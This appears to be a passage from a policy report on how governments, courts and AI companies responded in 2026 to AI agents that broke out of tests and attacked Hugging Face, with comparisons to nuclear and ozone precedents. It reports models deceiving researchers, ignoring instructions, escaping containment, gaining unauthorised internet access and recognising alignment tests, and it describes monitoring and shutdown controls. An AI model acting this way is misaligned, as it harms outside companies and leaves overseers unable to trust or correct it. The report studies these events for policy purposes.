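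The administration's actions changed more than its statements did. Hashim and colleagues write that by early December the task force had given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. They add that the MONITOR Act's requirement for approval before release would in effect formalise what the administration was already doing. An informal system can start quickly, as the June export controls showed, but a president can also drop it overnight. Without published standards, a company cannot know what it must do to pass, and the public cannot tell whether officials treat competitors equally.

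### State investigations and California's lawsuit

State attorneys general could act without Congress. Fifteen of them asked OpenAI on August 3 to preserve all its records on the Hugging Face attack, according to Dempsey's *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response*. They said the company might have broken state and federal laws, including those on consumer protection and data privacy. Alabama's attorney general followed on August 20 with a subpoena, a legally binding demand for documents and information.

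California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation in early September and issued a subpoena on September 30. By then he was investigating more than one incident. The state sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026).

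In August, another California agency had said that the same attack fell below the reporting threshold of the state's AI law. The two positions are consistent, because an event can be too minor to report under one law and still be grounds for a lawsuit under others. But California could then seek to punish a company for an incident that, according to a state agency, the company had no duty to report.

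A lawsuit can bring out evidence that a voluntary investigation leaves out. The outside investigators who visited OpenAI in August had no mandate to examine its safeguards, but a negligence claim over those safeguards makes them a central issue. But lawsuits are slow, and OpenAI may contest both the facts and whether the law applies. If the state wins or settles, the result will bind OpenAI and serve only as an example to other companies.

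### Europe, the United Kingdom and Australia

On August 2, twelve days after OpenAI's disclosure, the European Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine their providers. Legislators had set that date in 2024, so the timing was a coincidence.

By mid-October the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they test and contain their models, according to TNW's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). On December 4, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. Opening them in December would be about four and a half months after the disclosure, even though the Commission had its powers for almost all of that time. The EU already had a law, which saved it years of legislative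 work, but officials still had to gather facts and decide whether the law covered tests inside a company.

The best-documented British response came from the AI Security Institute, which stopped its own test in late July after models began acting against real people and services. It has continued to examine unreleased models, and reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 per cent of cases whether it was in an alignment test. That finding could help a regulator judge how far to trust test results, but the institute has no power to act on it.

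Australia's main public response came from Prime Minister Anthony Albanese, who complained that OpenAI had taken too long to reveal the Medicare incident. Albanese disclosed the incident on September 24, 98 days after it happened, according to the Associated Press timeline of AI safety developments. His complaint informed the public and somewhat embarrassed OpenAI, but it did not require companies to report future incidents sooner.

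### Did the incidents cause these responses?

The state investigations of the Hugging Face attack clearly would not have happened without it, but the incidents' effect on legislation is much harder to measure. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a "remarkable shift" in US policy debate that began with Mythos in April, so a simple comparison of the months before and after July 21 would overstate the incidents' effect.

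The midterm elections also make it harder to tell why politicians acted. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and the SAFE AI Act outline and the MONITOR Act appeared within about a month. Their sponsors may have been responding to the incidents, to voters or to the prospect of a friendlier Congress. Trump's softer tone in the autumn has as many possible explanations.

The companies were also lobbying. Some of their leaders called publicly for regulation in September. *Anthropic's AI Bill* (Tech Times UK, 2026), which is not a strong source, reports that Anthropic gave lawmakers a draft bill in October that would let the government act against a model only in cases of imminent, catastrophic risk. If that is right, a company that wanted regulation was also trying to limit it, and its lobbying could shape the final text of any law as much as the incidents do.

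The bills' contents are better evidence of the incidents' influence than their timing is. Subramanyam's containment proposal followed the attack and addressed the specific failure behind it. Rep. Sara Jacobs justifies the SAFE AI Act in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from her office, by pointing to models that break out of tests and hack other companies. But politicians also cite famous events to support what they already wanted. Sen. Adam Schiff, who is behind the MONITOR Act, referred to "rogue collusive AI agents" in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), but said in the same essay that he had been hearing about the existential threat for years.

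In June, the leading federal proposal would have overridden state AI laws for three years. By December, none of the three main proposals would override stronger state laws. The incidents may have made it harder to argue for fewer rules, but opposition to overriding state laws was already strong a year before the attack. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a moratorium on state AI laws, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

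The incidents probably made existing proposals more urgent and led to some new clauses. Nobody can say how many of the bills would have appeared without the incidents.

### Public opinion before and after

Most Americans already supported regulation. In August 2024 the Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 US adults, and 58 per cent worried more that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, while 21 per cent worried more that it would go too far. In a Gallup survey of 3,128 adults in spring 2025, 80 per cent wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if the rules slowed AI development.

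Polls taken after the incidents are less informative. The new House caucus cites midterm polling in which more than half of voters considered AI a major issue and 43 per cent trusted neither party to manage it, but Smalley gives no sample size. Hashim and colleagues report that a poll for the news site Transformer found that voters wanted the next president to back an AI slowdown.

These polls asked different questions, so they cannot show whether support rose after July. Support was already high, so the incidents may have changed how much people cared about regulation more than whether they favoured it. Politicians respond to both, because a voter who supports a policy but never thinks about it puts little pressure on them.

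A survey experiment could isolate the effect of an incident on public support for regulation. Researchers would randomly assign people to read about either the Hugging Face attack or something unrelated, then ask both groups the same questions about regulation. They would need about 1,500 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in support from 58 to 63 per cent. Even a clear result would apply only to the hours or days after reading, while Congress takes months or years to pass a law.

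### How long did earlier AI harms take to produce laws?

Two earlier harms did lead to legislation. In October 2023 a classmate used AI to make fake nude images of Elliston Berry, a 14-year-old in Texas, and shared them. Berry and her mother campaigned for a federal law, and Senator Ted Cruz introduced the Take It Down Act in June 2024. The act makes publishing such images a crime and requires websites to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. Trump signed it in May 2025, about 19 months after the images of Berry appeared.

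The second case concerns companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or romantic partner. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of intense conversations with one. His mother sued its maker that October. California's governor signed SB 243 in October 2025, again about 19 months after the death. The law requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, and adds protections for minors. New York had passed a narrower law in May 2025. In June 2026, 28 months after the death, senators were still introducing federal bills on chatbots and children, according to *Sens. Schiff, Curtis Unveil New Bipartisan Legislation to Protect Children* (2026), from the office of Sen. Adam Schiff.

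By this standard, the lack of a federal law 137 days after OpenAI's disclosure is normal. But the measured delay depends heavily on the starting date. Sexual deepfakes had been circulating online since late 2017, so people harmed by the earliest ones waited more than seven years for the federal law. These two cases also provide little evidence about how often harm leads to legislation, because both resulted in a law.

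Both laws were probably easier to pass than a law on frontier AI would be. In each case, a young victim's family could explain the harm to legislators, and the law required a fairly narrow change from companies. The Senate passed the Take It Down Act by unanimous consent, while Cruz's objection blocked Warner's AI Safety Board under the same procedure. The Hugging Face attack injured nobody, and the main proposals for frontier AI would create a new regulator that could stop a company from selling its most valuable product.

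If a frontier AI law also took 19 months from July 2026, it would pass in February 2028. With the 18-month delay in the SAFE AI Act draft, most of its measures would take effect in August 2029.

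## Do AI companies act on danger signs in their own models before harm occurs?

Until a federal law takes effect, American AI companies largely decide for themselves whether a model is safe enough to train, test or release. In 2026 OpenAI restricted work on one model and dropped the launch of another because of test results, but it made its broadest changes after the attack on Hugging Face. In February Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause unsafe development, and in November it announced that it had reached one of its own danger thresholds.

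### How an if-then commitment works

Most of these decisions rest on if-then commitments, which have four parts: a dangerous capability, a test for it, safeguards required once a model has it, and someone who decides whether a model has it. Transformer credits the idea to METR, Paul Christiano, Holden Karnofsky and the UK government, among others. Anthropic published the first such company policy in September 2023, and 11 other companies have followed, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

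Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024) gives an example of a commitment that applies once a model could advise a malicious amateur well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. The company could then offer the model only in ways that reliably stopped determined users from getting that advice, and would have to store it so securely that terrorists were highly unlikely to steal it. If the company could not do both, it should not release the model or even keep it.

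It is hard to test whether a model could help novices build a weapon. Ideally, researchers would give one group of novices a laboratory and the model, give another group only the laboratory, and see who built a weapon. They cannot run that experiment because it would produce real weapons. They can replace the dangerous pathogen with a harmless one, but such trials are slow and expensive, so most tests just ask the model questions about biology or chemistry. Answering questions is much easier than guiding someone through building a weapon. A model that fails these tests is therefore probably safe in this respect, but one that passes may still be unable to give that guidance. To allow for this uncertainty, a company can apply its safeguards once tests suggest that a model is near the threshold.

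People who disagree about when AI will become dangerous can still agree on a promise like this. Those who expect danger soon would get safeguards soon, while sceptics would expect the company to pay for little more than the tests.

The three best-known policies differ in what they require.

| Policy | Example of a threshold | What reaching it triggers | Room for exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | A model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help | Stricter controls on developing the model as well as releasing it | OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
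| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | AI doubles the pace of progress in AI capabilities | Work towards published safety goals | The goals are not binding, and Anthropic may pause but does not promise to |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework | A model gives serious help with weapons of mass destruction | Safeguards against theft and misuse | In the 2024 version, the company chose the safeguards case by case |

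Google DeepMind's September 2025 revision of its Frontier Safety Framework added a threshold for harmful manipulation and extended its safety reviews to some large internal uses of models. OpenAI has a *Frontier Governance Framework* that links its practices to California and EU law. It covers released models, but it covers internal models only in some cases, where a model might get around human oversight.

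Each company decides internally whether a model has reached a threshold. OpenAI refers serious cases to an internal Safety Advisory Group and a Safety and Security Committee. At Anthropic, a Responsible Scaling Officer oversees compliance. Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's directors, has been able to ask for an outside review of the company's risk reports.

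### What companies did, and when

The table sets measures that followed a test or forecast beside those that followed an incident.

| Date | Company | What prompted the measure | What the company did |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic | Tests could not rule out dangerous help with weapons | Applied its stricter "ASL-3" safeguards |
| By July 20, 2026 | OpenAI | New kinds of failure during limited internal use of a model | Paused staff access to the model |
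| Late July | OpenAI | The Hugging Face attack | Stopped research runs in which models could execute code or reach the internet |
| August 7 | OpenAI | Tests of a coming model, Astra | Paused work on Astra that did not meet new security rules |
| By August 18 | OpenAI | The attack and the Astra tests | Paused some training for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold |
| September 20 to October 1 | OpenAI | A research model gained limited internet access | Paused training and evaluation of its most capable models |
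| Reported September 29 | OpenAI | Internal tests of GPT-6.1 Astra | Dropped its planned October launch |

### Acting on a test result

AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) is a set of safeguards aimed mainly at people with modest resources who want chemical or biological weapons. It includes classifiers, programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers. Anthropic (2026) explains that its models had clearly come close to some thresholds without definitely passing them, so it applied the safeguards as a precaution. No attack had prompted the decision. Anthropic had planned the safeguards since at least October 2024 and could introduce them at a reasonable cost, which made acting early much easier than if its only option had been to stop.

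Anthropic also relaxed its ASL-3 security standard in the month it first applied it. According to the version history in Anthropic's (2026) account of the policy, a change on May 14, 2025 excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats that ASL-3 security had to withstand. The company called this a minor revision. The change was small compared with the safeguards themselves, but it shows why outsiders want to know whether a company has met its original standard or changed it.

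OpenAI made a similar decision about its model Astra. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that preliminary tests and expert judgement could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", the highest level in OpenAI's framework. Before it had a final answer, OpenAI restricted the model's access to networks and tools, paused activities that fell short of the new rules, and monitored every use of Astra as an agent.

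This was less drastic than the original rule. As Karnofsky described the framework in 2024, OpenAI could not develop a model further if it still rated as Critical after safeguards. In August 2026, the company allowed work on Astra to continue wherever the new controls were in place, and it launched GPT-6 Astra in September. The decision was also partly reactive. Seventeen days before it, OpenAI had admitted that less capable models had broken into another company, which gave its staff an unusually concrete reason to take the test results seriously.

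OpenAI probably sacrificed more in its decision on GPT-6.1 Astra, because it gave up a product launch. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model had ignored instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks. Hale (2026), in *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries*, describes the decision as a likely delay. Either way, OpenAI held back a model that had not harmed anyone outside the company. However, it had released GPT-6 Astra only weeks before, so it still had a new product to sell.

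Tests can also miss problems that ordinary use reveals. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how OpenAI gave some staff access to a model trained for very long tasks, then paused access after the model failed in ways that the tests before its internal release had not caught. OpenAI used the failures to design new tests. It published this account on July 20, the day its responders traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents.

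### Acting after an incident

An if-then commitment gives no protection if the company wrongly believes its models are far from the threshold that triggers it. OpenAI had a framework, thresholds and test results before July, but none of them prevented the attack. It had rated GPT-5.6 Sol at "High", one level below "Critical", and focused its monitoring on internal products and major training runs. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki said monitoring was not running on the model that escaped because the company had underestimated what the model could do.

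OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the company's August changes. Automated monitors now watch all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and all evaluations in which models at least as capable as Sol use tools. The system aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

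On June 27, OpenAI's on-call staff decided they did not have a reason to stop a run. Under the new rule, they would have needed a reason to let it continue. The rule should also lead to much faster shutdowns than on July 19, when the first ones took hours. However, monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing needed to run the models it covers.

These measures did not prevent another lapse. On September 20 OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI describes the rules that followed the 11-day pause. Frontier training has no live internet access, and a central system can cut off a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Staff must also write a safety case, which is an evidence-based argument that a model is safe enough. Each model needs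 a review before it moves from research to staff use and another before release. The second pause followed a much smaller event than the first, which suggests OpenAI had become quicker to pause.

OpenAI says that its August measures were not simply a reaction to the breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. That is partly fair, since the Astra results would have justified tighter security even without the attack. But the ban on weakly isolated test environments and the extension of monitoring to evaluations correct specific failures from July. OpenAI could have introduced both before the attack, because neither depended on anything it learned from Astra.

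### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Anthropic's original policy implied that the company would stop training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, removed that language. It also moved some of the most demanding safeguards, such as protection against model theft by hostile states, from Anthropic's own commitments to recommendations for the whole industry.

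Anthropic gave several reasons. It had expected thresholds to produce agreement about danger, but found a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing such easy tests did not show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to settle the matter, but the results were ambiguous. By the time such a study ended, more powerful models had appeared. Governments had also moved slowly, and one company could not meet the strictest security standards alone.

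Williams and Freund point out that the old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to recognise danger. If declaring that a model had crossed a threshold would trigger a costly pause, staff would be tempted to conclude that it had not. Removing the pause weakens that temptation but also makes a declaration less effective.

In return, Anthropic promised a public roadmap of safety goals and a risk report every three to six months. The reports cover some internal models and explain why the company chose to proceed. Anthropic kept its ASL-3 safeguards and promised to make a significant effort to match any rival's more effective safeguards at a comparable cost. In April it clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate.

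Critics say Anthropic broke its word. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes outsiders who now regard every company's safety commitments as nearly worthless, and asks why anyone else should make a promise that Anthropic could not keep. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* argues more broadly that a list made in 2020 of signs that should stop AI development would have included deceptive behaviour by a model. Such behaviour has since appeared, and development has continued.

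Anthropic's defenders reply that the promise was never absolute. Starting with the second version, a footnote in the policy allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund first reacted badly to the new version but came to think that openness about its limits was better than a promise Anthropic would not have kept. They still worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitment but not the new reports.

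Their argument is persuasive if the only alternative was a pause of unknown length. But OpenAI paused some training for two weeks in August without agreement from its rivals, so short pauses by a single company are possible. Anthropic could have kept a promise to pause for a fixed period after crossing a threshold, and used the time to run more tests and publish its evidence.

OpenAI had loosened its framework earlier. In April 2025 Fortune reported that the company would consider releasing even a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit focused on extreme risks, called this a race to the bottom. In July 2026 OpenAI also dissolved the preparedness team responsible for the framework, a move it described as streamlining before a possible stock market listing. The framework still worked well enough for OpenAI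 to restrict Astra in August. However, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026) reports that several senior safety staff had also left by then, including the head of safety systems. OpenAI therefore had to rewrite its main safety document without many of the people who knew it best.

Both companies revised their rules as their models approached the upper thresholds. Some revision is sensible, because OpenAI wrote most of its framework in 2023, when these dangers were still hypothetical. But a company can cancel an if-then commitment just before it would become burdensome. One remedy would be to let companies tighten their rules immediately but require a wait of several months and an outside review before they weaken any.

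### A threshold met on expectation

Anthropic's threshold for automated research concerns AI that speeds up AI development. Version 3.0 sets it at one year that brings as much progress as two years did at the average pace of 2018 to 2024. An April clarification specified that "progress" means progress in AI capabilities, and that doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough. The threshold applies if the company observes or expects such a speed-up.

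In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that this risk was low, partly because it relied on a small and loosely worded staff survey. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version, where it put the central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version.

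METR then spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, from August 12 to October 29, interviewing about 15 staff and examining internal data. It took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). On its main measure, an index combining many benchmarks, Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous 19 months (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

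The estimate is sensitive to the method. Other reasonable choices gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4 (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Most of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers, so it may be a weak guide to messier work.

METR tentatively estimates that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration. On the central estimate, progress is 90 per cent faster than before. AI's share of that is a 72 per cent increase, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one, just short of Anthropic's threshold of a doubling. The ends of the confidence interval give 1.4 and 2.4, so the true figure could be above or below the threshold. The comparison is also rough because METR measured against 2024 and 2025, while Anthropic's threshold uses an earlier period.

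Experts read this evidence differently. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was not writing on its behalf, thought that Anthropic had already crossed it.

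On November 10, five days after METR published, Anthropic stated in an amended filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on observations of current ones. This was anticipatory, because the company declared a danger before it believed the danger had arrived. Waiting for a clear observation would have been risky. If the pace of progress has doubled, an 11-week assessment covers as much progress as 22 weeks did before, and its results may be out of date by the time it ends.

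The declaration had modest consequences, however, and a company can more easily declare a threshold early when doing so commits it to little. Under version 3.0, reaching this threshold commits Anthropic to pursue the relevant goals in its roadmap, which it does not treat as binding. Anthropic recommends in the policy that every company at this point make a strong argument that catastrophe has not become significantly more likely, but it did not unconditionally promise to make one itself.

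Outsiders also cannot check the forecast. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. That is a serious reason, because publishing methods for faster AI research could increase the danger. But the redactions included METR's analysis of bottlenecks, according to Mowshowitz, and bottlenecks largely determine whether the acceleration will continue. He supports a proposal for Congress to subpoena the material. Giving a government evaluator confidential access would protect the same secrets without depending on the company's consent.

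### Why it is costly to act alone

A company that pauses loses time, customers and perhaps staff, while its rivals keep building similar models. *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, an essay from July 2026, guesses that removing any one company would slow the field by less than 10 per cent. Researchers and computing power would move to competitors, and the most cautious company would lose its influence over the rest. Anthropic gives much the same argument for its February decision.

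A simple model shows when this argument holds. Suppose two companies each choose whether to pause. Both pausing is worth 4 to each company, both continuing is worth 2, and pausing alone is worth 0. Continuing while the other pauses is worth 3, because the company gains a lead but the danger remains. If a company thinks its rival will pause with probability *p*, pausing is worth 4*p* on average, and continuing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Pausing is better only if *p* is above two-thirds. Two companies that would both prefer a joint pause could therefore both continue, because neither thinks the other is likely enough to pause.

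If the lead is worth 5 instead of 3, continuing is worth 2 + 3*p*, which is more than 4*p* at every level of trust. Reassurance would then achieve nothing, and only an enforceable rule could make both companies pause. Much of the disagreement about voluntary action is over which set of numbers is closer to the truth. The stock market listings that OpenAI and Anthropic are both preparing may push companies towards the second set.

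On August 14 Anthropic said that it did not need to pause its most capable models as long as it followed the safeguards in its risk report. Four days later OpenAI announced its pause, and Anthropic did not follow. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that OpenAI would have lost even more researchers without a pause. Pausing alone can therefore help a company as well as hurt it, at least when its own staff are alarmed. But OpenAI's pause was short and partial, so it is weak evidence about whether a company could sustain a six-month pause.

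### Calls for pacing, and the antitrust problem

On July 28, more than 1,000 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed after publication.

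The letter doesn't commit anyone to slowing down. Shakeel Hashim, the editor of Transformer, argues that its main purpose was to create common knowledge that many people in rival companies would stop if the others did. In the model above, this raises *p*. The letter helps much less with China, because American companies have little idea whether Chinese developers feel the same way, and neither country can yet easily verify what the other is training. This is why the signatories ask for new tools as well as an agreement.

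Company leaders have since asked for rules that would bind everyone. In September, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer called for mandatory national safety requirements in Lehane (2026), *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. Amodei called for a slowdown the same month, and his plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) includes outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and government power to block risky training. He also proposes a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. At twice the old pace of progress, a company does in 60 to 90 days what used to take four to six months, so the wait would delay a substantial advance.

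Amodei opposes a general pause. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk had backed Amodei's September call, but David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). Sacks has a point that large companies can afford audits and waiting periods more easily than small ones. A rule that applied only to developers of the most capable models would largely avoid that problem.

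The companies could agree to slow down, but US antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to limit what they produce. On September 18, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that their leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement. The Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) reports that Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

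The subscribers would have to prove that the companies made an agreement, and several executives voicing the same opinion in public is weak evidence of that. Even a weak case can discourage cooperation, because company lawyers may advise against the detailed private talks that a joint pause would need. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts who responded opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance could make clear that companies may share warnings and safety methods, which doesn't require agreeing on release dates.

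American courts generally protect competitors who jointly lobby for a law, and a company that waits because the law requires it has not made a private agreement with its rivals. Antitrust law therefore gives companies that want to slow down together a strong reason to seek regulation, so the timing of any joint pause depends largely on Congress.

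## When have disasters and near misses in other fields led to new rules?

Congress can act fairly quickly after a disaster. In March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez hit a reef off Alaska and spilled about 10 million gallons of oil. The Oil Pollution Act, which phased in double hulls for tankers, became law 17 months later. School shootings dominate American politics for weeks but seldom change the law. Political scientists have two well-known theories about why shocks have such different results.

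### Policy windows and focusing events

The political scientist John Kingdon set out the first theory in 1984. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) traces it to the "garbage can" model of organisations, in which problems, solutions and decision-makers move independently and meet partly by chance. Kingdon applied this idea to the US government. According to Cairney and Zahariadis's *Multiple streams analysis* (2016), he argued that major change needs three things at once: attention to a problem, a workable solution, and politicians with the motive and opportunity to adopt it. When all three are present, a "policy window" opens, but most windows close before anyone uses them.

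Attention can shift in a day, but a workable proposal takes years of drafting, criticism and revision, so advocates prepare solutions in advance and wait for a suitable problem. Kingdon's theory predicts that a disaster will change little if no proposal is ready or politicians are unwilling to act, and that most laws passed after a disaster will be based on proposals that predate it. The Oil Pollution Act fits the theory because Congress had been deadlocked over oil spills for years before the Exxon Valdez ran aground.

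In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland compared the politics of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. He defined a potential focusing event as one that is sudden and fairly rare, causes harm or reveals possible future harm, affects a particular place or group, and becomes known to the public and policymakers at almost the same time. He predicted that such events would push an issue onto the agenda more strongly than slow or scattered harm. He called them "potential" because nobody can tell beforehand how much attention an event will get.

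Later research suggests that one event is often not enough to bring about new rules. In *During Disaster*, DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021) review this research and report that windows for policy change tend to open after experience with a problem has built up. Medical research ethics is an example. In 1964 Americans learned that doctors in New York had injected elderly patients with live cancer cells without their consent. AI Impacts reports that hearings and lawsuits followed and that hospitals set up more review committees. But Congress passed the National Research Act only in 1974, after two further scandals. One was the Tuskegee study, in which researchers left hundreds of Black men with syphilis untreated for decades.

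Kingdon's theory is hard to prove wrong because, if a law fails, someone can always say that the politics were not ready. Cairney and Zahariadis ask whether such flexible concepts can be measured. A fair test has to establish what was ready before anyone knew the result.

### Three nuclear accidents

The accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania began on March 28, 1979, when a relief valve stuck open while the instruments indicated that it was closed. Operators did not realise that the reactor was losing cooling water, and part of its core melted. The industry had already had a warning in September 1977, when a similar valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. Operators there also misread the situation, but the reactor was running at low power and escaped serious damage. More than a year before the Pennsylvania accident, an engineer at the company that supplied both reactors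 urged it to send operators clearer instructions, but it had not done so when the accident happened.

The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island did very little physical harm but led to extensive reforms. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* estimates that the 2 million people nearby received an average radiation dose of about a sixth of that from a chest X-ray. The commission required better operator training and immediate notification of significant events, and it stationed at least two inspectors near every plant. Within nine months of the accident, the industry had created its own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, according to the Nuclear Energy Institute's *Lessons From the 1979 Accident at Three Mile Island*.

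These reforms came quickly partly because the commission had existed since 1975 and could tighten many rules without a new law. The accident was only partly responsible for the changes. AI Impacts notes that safety regulation was already getting stricter and companies had already cancelled many planned plants.

The Three Mile Island accident did not lead to a treaty. The United States could correct its own failures, and the accident had not harmed its neighbours. But NucNet's *Three Mile Island led to sweeping and permanent changes* reports that it sped up an existing plan by the UN-linked International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to send expert teams to review safety at plants that invited them. The scheme began in 1982. *The IAEA Emergency Response System* adds that the accident also prompted the agency to write guidelines on how countries should exchange information about a nuclear emergency.

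Those guidelines proved useful after April 26, 1986, when a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine and spread radioactive material across Europe. Soviet specialists had found one of the design flaws in 1983, during tests at a plant in Lithuania. Inserting the control rods, which should shut the reactor down, could briefly increase its power. They had not corrected this flaw at Chernobyl. The Soviet government kept quiet about the explosion until workers at a Swedish power station detected the radiation two days later.

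On May 21, less than four weeks after the explosion, the IAEA's board decided to have government experts draft two agreements. The experts could build on the agency's older guidelines on assistance and information exchange, which it later published together with the working drafts. Countries from both Cold War blocs were already members of the agency. Member states adopted the *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) at a special session on September 24–26, five months after the explosion, and it took effect on October 27. They adopted a second convention, on emergency assistance, at the same session.

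Governments negotiated the conventions quickly, partly because the conventions required little of them. The first obliges a country to notify others of an accident that could send significant radiation across a border, and it now has 136 parties, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)*. Reporting accidents with nuclear weapons is voluntary under it. Neither convention requires safer reactors. Governments did not adopt a treaty on the safety of nuclear power plants until 1994, and it relies mainly on general duties and review by other countries.

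In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off the power that the Fukushima plant in Japan needed to cool its reactors. The accident released less radiation than Chernobyl but received the same top rating on the international scale. The plant's owner had calculated in 2008 that a tsunami of more than 15 metres was possible there, but had not built defences against one. Although the IAEA was larger and more experienced than in 1986, its members agreed only on a non-binding action plan, about six months after the accident. When Switzerland later proposed a binding amendment to the 1994 treaty, other governments settled for a declaration in 2015.

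National responses were much stronger. Japan created a new regulator and shut down all its reactors, though it later restarted some. Germany decided to abandon nuclear power. Governments may have seen less need for a treaty because most of the contamination fell on Japan or the Pacific, and because they had already filled the two most obvious gaps in international law after Chernobyl. Filling gaps after one accident can therefore make the response to the next one look weaker than it is.

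### The ozone hole

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. Industry disputed this prediction from chemistry, but the United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978. In May 1985 British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, soon known as the ozone hole. In September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which initially required richer countries to halve their use of CFCs.

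Governments adopted the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer in March 1985, two months before the discovery appeared in print. The convention set no limits on CFCs, but it committed countries to cooperate and gave them a framework to which they could add limits later. People often say the discovery produced a treaty, the Montreal Protocol, in 28 months, which leaves out this earlier step. AI Impacts lists both agreements as results of the discovery, although the convention predates its publication.

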